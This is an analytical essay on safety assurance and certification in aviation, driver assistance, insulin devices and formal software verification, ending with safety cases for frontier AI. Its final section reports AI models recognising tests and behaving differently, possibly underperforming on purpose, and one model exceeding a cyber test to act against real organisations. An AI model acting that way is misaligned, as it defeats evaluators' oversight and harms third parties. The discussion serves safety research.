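The FAA nonetheless treats diversion to less-assured aircraft as a reason to relax its rules. In 2017 it replaced many detailed design requirements for small aircraft with broader performance goals, which manufacturers can meet in different ways. *Performance-Based Aircraft Certification Takes Off!* (2019), an issue of the agency's own safety magazine, called this a quiet revolution. In July 2025 the agency went further with the MOSAIC rule, which expanded the light-sport category by removing its weight limit and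 allowing more seats and better performance. Makers of these factory-built aircraft declare that the aircraft meet industry standards instead of going through full certification.

AIN's *FAA Announces Final MOSAIC Rule* (2025) quotes the FAA as hoping that owners deciding between an experimental and a light-sport aircraft will choose the light-sport one, which is "higher on the safety continuum". The FAA's page on the rule, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)*, gives the same aim. But the rule could also attract people who would otherwise have bought a fully certified aircraft, which is higher still on the continuum. The agency points to the light-sport category's good safety record since 2004, but that record comes from smaller and simpler aircraft than the new rule allows. Aerospace America notes that the changes to aircraft certification took effect in July 2026,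 a year after publication, so there is no accident record yet to show the rule's net effect on safety.

### Driver assistance and Tesla

California has some of the strictest American rules for driverless cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced them in April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A developer must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy cars commercially. It must also submit a safety case, and the DMV will evaluate the substance of that case, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. Seven kinds of change, including a change in the days of operation, require a permit modification, which can mean more test miles and more documents.

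A Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise at all times, needs none of this. The January draft of the rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), applied only to Levels 3 to 5 and excluded driver assistance. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can handle junctions, roundabouts and motorway exits, but Tesla classes it as Level 2. In *Article 39*, its submission to European regulators, the company points out that the industry defines levels by what the designer intends rather than what the technology can do. A developer can therefore largely choose which rules apply by deciding whether to make the driver responsible, though the draft let the DMV check the developer's classification against any relevant evidence, including media reports.

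California has been uneasy about this for years. In late 2020 Tesla told the DMV that FSD would remain Level 2 even after full release (Axios, *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous*, 2021). In January 2022 the DMV was reconsidering whether its driverless rules should apply to FSD, which would have forced Tesla to report all its crashes (Insurance Journal, *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test*, 2022).

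Tesla faced a penalty in California for its advertising. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, because the cars could not drive themselves. Tesla had already changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences, according to *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

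A great many people use Tesla's FSD software. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports about 30 times the distance that Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. But hardly any of these drivers chose FSD over a driverless car, since nobody would sell them one. Without FSD, most would have driven themselves.

The cost of a permit probably wasn't what kept Tesla at Level 2. In 2020 the company told the California DMV that its software could not recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones or bad weather. Selling that software as driverless would almost certainly have killed people. If California's permit rule helped keep a human at the wheel, it did some good, and Level 2 was the better category for the product. Price and marketing also favoured Level 2, because Tesla could sell the software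 to owners of ordinary cars with cameras and give it an ambitious name. The rule's weakness is that developers must give the state a safety case for systems above Level 2 but nothing similar for Level 2 systems, however much of the driving the software does.

Safety then depends on whether supervision works. Tesla argues that critics should consider FSD's driver monitoring as well as its driving, because a camera watches the driver and the car issues escalating warnings, then slows to a stop if the driver doesn't respond. The company reports fewer major collisions with FSD than with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic braking: 69% fewer on arterial roads, 50% fewer on smaller urban through roads and 40% fewer on local streets.

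Tesla acknowledges that these figures do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If drivers switched FSD on only when local streets were 40% safer than usual, the advantage there would disappear. Chance and good weather are less likely to explain the 69%, but drivers also take over when they see trouble coming. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30. Senators Markey and Blumenthal objected to this in a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June, and pointed out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

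The senators' other complaints are about Tesla's comparison with the average American car, which is older and which Tesla judged by a broader definition of a serious crash. Tesla considers the comparison within its own fleet more valid, and this comparison does avoid those two problems. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, concluded that nothing useful follows from the company's claims. That is fair about the size of the benefit, but the same flaws also prevent the data from showing that FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving.

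The federal regulator NHTSA reported in 2024 that foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes involving Tesla's older Autopilot system. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the agency's review of nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. In these crashes, the software did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. At 60 miles per hour a car covers 176 feet in two seconds, so a late warning leaves even an attentive driver little chance to avoid a crash. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA thought that gaps in Tesla's data could have hidden others.

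In March 2026 NHTSA moved this investigation to its next stage, an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). A separate investigation concerns cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. When it opened, NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries (Xinhua, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, 2025). Hill and Parkinson found more deaths in partly redacted federal records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026).

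These crashes show that supervision sometimes fails, but not how often. At the average American rate of recent years, 8.2 billion miles of driving would involve roughly 90 to 100 deaths, so even a few dozen deaths would not make FSD worse than human drivers. But much of the FSD mileage was probably on motorways, where deaths per mile are lower, so it should be compared with a lower figure.

In Europe, authorities must approve even Level 2 systems, so Tesla could not avoid review by staying at that level. The company sought exemptions from UN rules that limit what driver assistance may do. It argued that the limits make the system less usable, so people stick with ordinary driving, which is less safe. Vasquez's *Tesla Published Its First European FSD Safety Report* describes the first results from the Netherlands, where Tesla owners drove 23.6 million kilometres with FSD from April to early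 June 2026. At Tesla's North American rate, that distance would produce about three major collisions, far too few to test the company's argument.

Where a system is deployed can matter as well as what category it falls into. In September 2026, Tesla began a commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. On the same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the vehicle, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Texas requires less before deployment than California, but Tesla also has its headquarters in Austin, so launching there is weak evidence that California's rules drove the company away.

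### Home-built insulin systems

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, and the dose is hard to get right. Too little damages the body over time, while too much can cause severe hypoglycaemia, in which blood sugar falls so low that the person needs help and may die. A closed-loop system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump automatically. In the US, a company needs the FDA's permission to sell one, but a patient can assemble one for personal use without it.

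From 2013, patients and parents who were tired of waiting for such a product organised under the slogan "We Are Not Waiting". In 2015 some of them published OpenAPS, a set of instructions and code for connecting a sensor and a pump through a small computer. The early systems relied on a security flaw in old Medtronic pumps that let other devices send them commands, so patients who wanted a home-built system needed a vulnerable pump. In 2019 Medtronic recalled those pumps because an attacker could use the same flaw to deliver an overdose.

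Nobody keeps a register of people who use these systems, but by 2020 there were at least several thousand, compared with well over a million Americans with type 1 diabetes. With so few people switching, the rule was very unlikely to increase total harm by diverting users. If 1% of users divert and the other numbers stay at 10 and 5, the harm in the substitute would have to exceed 500 for that to happen. Delaying commercial systems did more total harm to the much larger group of patients who kept working out their own doses than to those who switched.

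The home-built systems also seem to have been safer than what their users had before. Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, randomly assigned 97 children and adults in New Zealand to an open-source system or to an ordinary pump with a sensor. After 24 weeks, the open-source group's time in the target glucose range had risen from 61% to 71% of the day, while the other group's had fallen from 58% to 55%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Neither group had any severe hypoglycaemia. The trial was too small to rule out rare disasters, and researchers gave participants the system and a new pump, so it didn't test whether patients can safely build one alone. Lewis also helped to create OpenAPS.

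*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop Open Source Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Lum et al., 2021) followed 558 people who built their own Loop systems. Their time in the target glucose range rose from 67% to 73%. Reported severe hypoglycaemia fell from 181 events per 100 person-years to 19, but the first figure relies on participants' memories of the previous three months, and some may have started using Loop because they had just had a bad spell. Participants were also motivated and already had good glucose control. In 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorised devices after one patient's home-assembled combination of devices delivered too much insulin.

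Assurance explains only part of why people built these systems. The FDA approved Medtronic's first closed-loop product in September 2016, about three months after the company applied, although the trials before that took much longer. Patients kept building their own afterwards. Medtronic's system aimed for a fixed glucose level, while the home-built ones let users choose a lower target and, increasingly, their own pump. *Why #WeAreNotWaiting* (Braune et al., 2021), a survey of 897 users and carers in 35 countries, found that the main motive was better glucose control and that the lack of a commercial system was another.

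Tidepool, a US non-profit, set out to turn the Loop software into an approved product. It applied to the FDA at the end of 2020, using data from the people Lum and colleagues had followed, and received clearance in January 2023. Tidepool still needed a company to sell the software with a pump, and American patients could not buy the two together until mid-2025. The wait after clearance was longer than the wait for the FDA's decision.

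## When assurance demands improve engineering and when they produce paperwork

An assurance demand that delays a product or drives some users away can still be worthwhile if it makes the product much better. Tuohey argues in *Lessons From Practices and Standards in Safety-Critical and Regulated Sectors* that a genuine effort to meet a standard brings improvements that would otherwise be hard to motivate. A strict rule can also make the old ways of producing evidence so expensive that firms look for better ones. Airbus is probably the best example, since it began to prove properties of its flight software that it had previously only tested.

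### Proof for ordinary code

In 1996, on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, a program tried to store a number in a space too small for it. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself about 40 seconds after launch. This was a run-time error, a type of fault that also includes dividing by zero and reading past the end of a table. Tests can easily miss these errors, which may occur only with an unusual combination of inputs.

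Astrée, which researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing in 2001, searches for run-time errors without running the program, a method called static analysis. Like the verifiers for neural networks, Astrée works with ranges instead of single values. Suppose a program divides by the airspeed minus 50, and the airspeed can be anything from 0 to 400. The divisor could be zero, so Astrée raises an alarm. If the program first checks that the airspeed is above 60, the divisor must lie between 10 and 350, and the alarm disappears. Some alarms are false because the calculated ranges are too wide. But if Astrée raises no alarms, the program has no run-time errors, as long as its inputs stay within the ranges the engineers specified.

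False alarms were the main obstacle, since an engineer has to investigate each one. The researchers adapted Astrée to the digital filters and other calculations common in flight control, and cut the alarms on one large program from about 1,200 to 11. In November 2003 Astrée analysed the 132,000 lines of the Airbus A340's main flight control program in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC and raised no alarms. Airbus then used it on the A380's software before that aircraft first flew in 2005. Airbus also used another tool, Caveat, to prove that individual functions in some level A programs met their specifications, which allowed it to drop the separate tests of those functions.

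These proofs hold only for the input ranges that engineers assume. Ariane 5's faulty code came from Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the number small enough to avoid an overflow. An analyser given the Ariane 4 ranges would have found nothing wrong.

A proof about the code that engineers write also doesn't guarantee how the aircraft will behave, because a compiler translates that code into machine instructions. Compilers can introduce faults, especially when they optimise a program to run faster. Airbus therefore turned off most optimisation for its most critical software so that engineers could match the compiled code to the original, and this assurance demand made the software slower.

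CompCert, a compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French institute Inria, recovers some of that speed. It comes with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the original code specifies, even after optimisation. When Airbus engineers tried it on flight control software, the longest time the program could take fell by about 12% on average. Flight computers must finish each round of calculations by a fixed deadline, so the time saved could go to additional functions. Other researchers tested compilers with random programs and reported more than 325 new bugs. In six processor-years of testing CompCert, they found no mistranslations in the parts the proof covered.

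### How a proof earns certification credit

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use a proof in place of some reviews and tests. According to Rushby, the proof must meet two main conditions. The mathematical model must include everything the real software can do, though it may include more, and the method of analysis must never miss an error of the kind it looks for. False alarms are therefore acceptable. The developer must also show that the tool is reliable enough to replace those reviews and tests.

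Measuring test coverage exposes vague requirements and stray code, but developers who use proof instead of tests can't measure it. Under DO-333, they must show by other means that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code. If the proof concerns the source code, they must also show that it still holds after compilation, and CompCert could help with this. They must still run some tests on the aircraft's computer.

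A fuller proof takes far more work than an Astrée analysis. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, published a proof that the code of seL4, an operating-system kernel, behaves exactly as specified. A kernel is the central program that controls what other programs on a computer can do.

| | Astrée on the A340 | CompCert | seL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | No run-time errors | Compiled program matches the original | Code matches its full specification |
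| Size | 132,000 lines of code | 42,000 lines of compiler and proof | 8,700 lines of code, 200,000 lines of proof |
| Effort | 80 minutes of computing, after years of developing the tool | About 3 person-years | 2.2 person-years for the kernel, about 20 for the proof |

The seL4 proof has 23 lines for each line of code and took nine times as much work as building the kernel. About nine of the proof's 20 person-years went into tools that other projects could reuse, and Klein and colleagues thought they could build and prove a similar kernel in eight person-years altogether. At that rate, a 50,000-line program would take about 46 person-years, compared with roughly 30 for level A at the midpoint of Eurocontrol's figures. The comparison is rough, because proofs tend to grow faster than programs and automation has improved since 2009.

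The proof revealed 144 defects in the kernel's code, in addition to the 16 already found through ordinary use and a conversion to another type of processor. But the proof also made the kernel harder to change. One large new feature took several months to design and write, then 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

Certification is only partly responsible for these methods. No regulator required researchers to develop CompCert or seL4. Strict rules gave Airbus a reason to use such research, but DO-178B's emphasis on testing made it harder to get certification credit for a proof. DO-333, the supplement covering formal methods, appeared in December 2011, about seven years after Airbus applied Astrée to the A380. A demand is more likely to encourage better methods if it specifies what developers must show and lets them choose how.

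### How the Nimrod safety case assumed its conclusion

On 2 September 2006 a fire broke out on a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan, soon after it refuelled in the air. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed and reached a pipe at about 400 degrees. The pipe dated from about 1969 and the permanent refuelling equipment from about 1989.

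The Ministry of Defence began requiring safety cases for military aircraft in 2002. BAE Systems did most of the work on the Nimrod's safety case, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The official inquiry found that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the crash.

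Haddon-Cave's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case was supposed to test that belief, but people at each stage assumed it was true. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the risk of fire from the hot pipe, but gave the impression that it had finished. A team at the ministry then rated that risk "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

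Thirty years of flying was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because the refuelling equipment had been fitted for only about half that time, and the aircraft were ageing and flying more demanding missions. Crews had reported fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and in 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) says that the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod did not help write its safety case, and that few of them knew it existed. He found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote enormous documents, partly to justify their fees, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process instead of whether the argument was right. A judge investigating the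 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash had already heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases.

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the armed forces to write shorter ones themselves, with help from crews and engineers, and to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The ministry later rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues. But Defence Equipment & Support, part of the ministry, says the review did lead to an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority.

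### The assumption behind the 737 MAX

Boeing certified the 737 MAX by following standards, without a safety case of this kind, but that process also left an assumption untested. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled at steep nose-up angles, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. At first MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and needed two signals, a steep angle and a strong g-force. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the maximum stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

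Boeing rated an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Investigators for the US House transportation committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

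That rating determined how much protection the design needed. Rushby explains that the tolerable rate for a major failure is about one in 100,000 flight hours, ten thousand times the rate for a catastrophic one. The rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe also did not apply, and Boeing let MCAS rely on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

In October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down. MCAS could push again five seconds after each time the pilots corrected it, and it did so more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after another false sensor reading. Both times the software did what its requirements specified, so neither Astrée nor a proof like seL4's would have found a fault in the code. The NTSB found that Boeing had not tested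 in a simulator how pilots would cope with MCAS while also facing all the warnings that a bad sensor sets off.

The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees. The US transportation department's inspector general reported that the FAA's test pilots knew about the more powerful version of MCAS but that key certification engineers did not. In a 2016 internal survey of the Boeing employees who did this work, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

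The cost of certification may have made the information worse. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to buy the aircraft without paying for simulator training. Its staff noted in 2013 that describing MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training, so they preferred to describe it as an addition to an existing one. Firms have a reason to understate a change when a regulator makes large changes much more expensive than small ones.

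### Why good rules sometimes fail

Rushby thinks aviation benefits from experienced firms, slow change and careful investigation of accidents. He thinks it also benefits because manufacturers work closely with their suppliers, so they miss fewer problems in how systems interact. Some of these advantages were present in both failures.

| Possible safeguard | Nimrod | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced firm | Yes | Yes |
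| Slow change | An old aircraft, but in new use | An old design, but with a late change to MCAS |
| Learning from incidents | The burst duct in 2004 did not lead anyone to reassess the fire risk properly | After the first crash, the FAA estimated about 15 more over the fleet's life without a fix, but let flights continue |
| Informed, independent review | The adviser had not read the reports | Boeing staff did much of the review, and key FAA engineers lacked information |

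Experience was clearly not enough to prevent these failures. Liability has probably made some medical devices safer, but Boeing made these mistakes even though it had a great deal to lose, and the crashes cost it about $20 billion. The most plausible explanation is the lack of informed, independent review in both cases. Two failures can't prove this, though, and most other airliners have excellent records despite going through a similar system of delegated review.

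The kind of evidence also matters, because what engineers hope to find can sway a judgement about whether a hazard is "tolerable" or "major", but it doesn't change which alarms Astrée raises. Tools have been most successful at checking code, and coding errors were already a rare cause of flight software failures. Proof has made checking code cheaper and the software faster, but it has probably prevented fewer crashes than better judgement about hazards would have.

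### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, blames the method as well as the people who use it. A safety case is meant to show that a system is safe, and confirmation bias leads people to notice evidence that supports what they set out to show. An engineer asked to show that a pipe is safe might look up its inspection record, but would look for fuel nearby if asked how the pipe could start a fire. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) therefore wants analysts to look for ways a system could be unsafe.

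MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the result as a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or impossible to produce.

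Peter Wilkinson, a former British regulator, helped develop the safety case rules for North Sea oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he accepts that confirmation bias is a problem but argues that the remedy is a strong regulator who challenges the safety case. He also disputes Leveson's statement that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. She gave no source, and the British data he cites start only in the late 1990s, several years after the new rules.

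Wilkinson objects that Leveson relies too much on the Nimrod and leaves out the positive findings of a review she cites, carried out in 2003 by the consultancy Vectra. The review found good support for the view that safety cases had improved how offshore firms identified and controlled hazards. Some firms had never examined their operations so systematically before. The review also found that, in one or two cases, the cost may have made it uneconomic to keep operating. Wilkinson is hardly neutral, since he helped to write the rules, but the Vectra findings suggest that a safety case can be more than paperwork.

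Leveson's supporters also have to explain why other forms of certification would be less vulnerable to confirmation bias than safety cases. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) asked why the company employees who review civil aircraft for the FAA don't suffer badly from it. The 737 MAX suggests that they sometimes do. This weakens his defence of those reviewers but supports his broader point that the problem isn't specific to safety cases, since Boeing's process didn't use one. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, from the same mailing list, an engineer reports that some companies present identical arguments for the same equipment under both kinds of certification.

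Safety-case specialists have accepted part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, call the worry about confirmation bias credible but reject the claim that developers write safety cases only after finishing a product. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists both confirmation bias and late assurance as faults of current practice. It recommends examining why a system may be unsafe, which is close to what Leveson wanted. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether engineers who know about the bias can avoid it.

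### Separating the demand from the culture

A good safety record doesn't show that the rules caused it. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, point out that careful developers may both follow standards and write safe software. Several participants at a workshop they organised thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. If so, a strict demand would mainly help by improving weaker teams or keeping them out, and those teams might not learn much from copying the best teams' documents.

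To isolate the effect of an assurance demand, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the developers, product and regulator as similar as possible. Habli and colleagues outline such a study for aircraft software, which would compare a structured safety case, a detailed list of hazards and the usual DO-178C documents. Researchers would first measure how well engineers understood the ways their software could contribute to an accident, then count software-related safety events over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest the study might find, for example, that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for an ordinary wheel-braking system but reduces failures in an aircraft that taxis by itself.

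Nobody has done this, mainly because a company would have to pay for assurance more than once. Firms also keep their defect records confidential, and few professional engineers can spare the time to take part. After DO-178B had been in use for two decades, there was still no public data on which of its objectives work.

Accidents are too rare to fill the gap. Suppose two equally large fleets follow different rules, and one set of rules halves the rate of serious software failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to see about 70 such failures, 46 in one fleet and 23 in the other. Airliners would be grounded before that many occurred.

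Leveson's narrower claim would be much easier to test. Researchers could give engineers a design with known faults, ask one randomly chosen group to show that it was safe and another to find how it could fail, and count the faults each group found. A contributor to the *Next Accident Awaits* discussion proposed similar experiments, including one on whether an explicit safety argument helps or hinders reviewers looking for weaknesses.

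## What a safety case for frontier AI would have to show

AI developers have started writing safety arguments without waiting for such experiments. A frontier AI model is harder to show to be safe than a fuel pipe or a wheel brake, because it can write software, give medical advice and carry out long tasks on a computer by itself.

### Ways to argue that a model is safe

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four categories. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, or that people can trust it not to cause one. The fourth, deferring to the judgement of credible AI advisers, would matter only if AI systems became much more powerful.

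The simplest argument is that a model isn't capable of causing serious harm, and developers mostly relied on it in 2024 (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI*). This argument gets weaker as models improve. In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, and the tests could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

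Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer can argue that safeguards will stop anyone from using it. The safeguards have to work against people who keep trying. If a filter misses one in 1,000 of an attacker's attempts, and the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 1,000 attempts. The safeguards also have to be switched on. Anthropic has filters that block help with biological weapons, but they did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing how well the filters recognise dangerous requests would not have revealed that they were off.

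To argue that a model is trustworthy, a developer needs evidence that it behaves well even when it could do harm. Most of that evidence comes from tests, and a model may behave differently if it recognises one. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests. The 3/T rule puts its rate of bad behaviour below 0.3%. But if it recognised 900 of the tests and would have behaved well in those however it behaves outside tests, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to 3%.

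In one test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When the institute later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

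### One claim, from the top to the test scores

Goemans and colleagues, from the UK institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote a template for arguing that a model cannot cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. They break this claim into successively narrower claims until test results can support them. They also list "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail despite its evidence. The table follows one series of claims from the broadest to the narrowest.

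| Claim | Support | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Separate arguments for familiar and novel kinds of attack | A novel attack could do harm before anyone responds |
| Familiar kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk | A list of attackers, methods and targets, with outside review | Governments keep some methods secret |
| The model can't make a technical non-expert as good as a cybersecurity apprentice at attacking critical infrastructure | Test tasks that stand in for finding and exploiting software flaws | Testers may pick tasks the model does badly on |
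| Failing the test tasks means the model can't give that help | Expert opinion, and trials of how people at each skill level perform | Volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers |
| The model scores below the pass mark | Test results and independent review | Errors in running or interpreting the tests |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Further training, better prompts, extra tools, outside audit | Attackers may have better data, or the model may underperform on purpose |

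The tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. They are easy to mark because the model either finds the string or doesn't. An attack on a power station also involves choosing a target, avoiding detection and recovering from mistakes over several weeks. Unless success at the challenges predicts success at such an attack, a low score isn't evidence that the model couldn't carry one out.

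This is probably the weakest step in the branch. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the argument loses credibility without reliable data on how much a model helps real people. Such data is expensive to collect, and volunteers in an experiment have different motives from criminals. The template also measures whether a model makes an attacker more skilled, so it could miss a model that lets an already skilled attacker strike 1,000 targets instead of ten.

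Developers are supposed to test the easiest attacks first, on the theory that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This reasoning works for people, who usually learn simple skills before difficult ones, but AI models' abilities are more uneven. A model might fail at a routine task because it misreads a menu, yet find a flaw that experts had missed in a program.

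Several of the template's claims have no evidence behind them. For example, it assumes that poor testing and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons a model might score below its real ability. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought existing models were very unlikely to underperform on purpose. Two years later, Anthropic was treating deliberate underperformance as one of the ways its models might cause a catastrophe.

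Even good evidence for each claim can leave the conclusion uncertain. Goemans and colleagues treat claims as either true or false, but suggest that developers could give them probabilities. If the argument needs eight independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. For the whole argument to reach 99%, each claim would need about 99.9%. If a claim fails, the developer no longer has a sound argument that the model is safe, though the model may still be safe.

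One remedy is to set a cautious limit on a model's score. Suppose an apprentice solves 40% of the challenges, and better prompts and tools might later raise a model's score by 15 percentage points. The developer would then accept only models that score below 25%. A model that scores 30% might be harmless, but its developer would have to restrict it, add safeguards or find another argument that it is safe.

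### How AI differs from the older fields

Nobody can list the right response to every request people might send to a general-purpose model, especially because it has so many uses. The same model may help a hospital, a bank and a teenager doing homework, whereas a program that controls thrust reversers does one job on one type of aircraft. A developer could restrict the safety case to a few uses, but the model would then lose much of its value.

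AI also has no agreed equivalent of aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Goemans and colleagues chose the phrase "no unacceptable cyber risk" instead of a number because they thought nobody could reliably check a numerical limit. Their choice is honest, but a developer and a critic could accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether the model passes.

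Hostile users are a greater problem for AI than for most of aviation, because people who want to misuse a model search for its weaknesses and share what they find.

Test recognition has a precedent in the older fields. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and cut emissions only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. AI developers can also monitor their models in real use, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits. But unlike Volkswagen's engineers, an AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently in tests.

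AI developers have some advantages over aircraft makers. They can run exact copies of a model millions of times, keep records of what it does and withdraw it from their own servers within hours. They lose the last advantage if they publish the model's weights, because anyone can keep a copy. Goemans and colleagues therefore think a safety case for an open model may need more foresight.

### Criticism and replies

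Feakins and colleagues at the University of York, a centre of research on safety cases in older industries, object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following much of the method. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because they made careful design decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument. Most AI safety cases instead rest on testers finding no serious problem in a finished model.

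If developers started the safety case before training, they could use it to change the model. Feakins and colleagues would reduce the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon by first removing dangerous material from its training data. Developers can't find all such material in so much text, so they would also train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add safeguards for requests that still get through. Someone would have to accept responsibility for the remaining risk. Removing data may make the model less useful to biologists, and a developer can weigh that loss much more easily before training than afterward.

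The York researchers also criticise how the cyber template deals with novel attacks. The claim is that the model poses no risk of them, but the evidence offered is that the developer will watch for such attacks, revise its safety case and take the model offline if necessary. A developer could do all this with a model that makes novel attacks easy. Goemans and colleagues had themselves listed two weaknesses in this part of the argument: the harm might happen too fast for the developer to respond, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product.

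The criticism about design is less damaging to the template than to the way developers might use it. Goemans and colleagues wrote the template for decisions about release, and said that decisions about training matter too. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss a model's whole life cycle. The alternative that Feakins and colleagues propose is still only an illustration. It covers two hazards, biological and similar weapons and a deceptive model, and does not show how much risk would remain.

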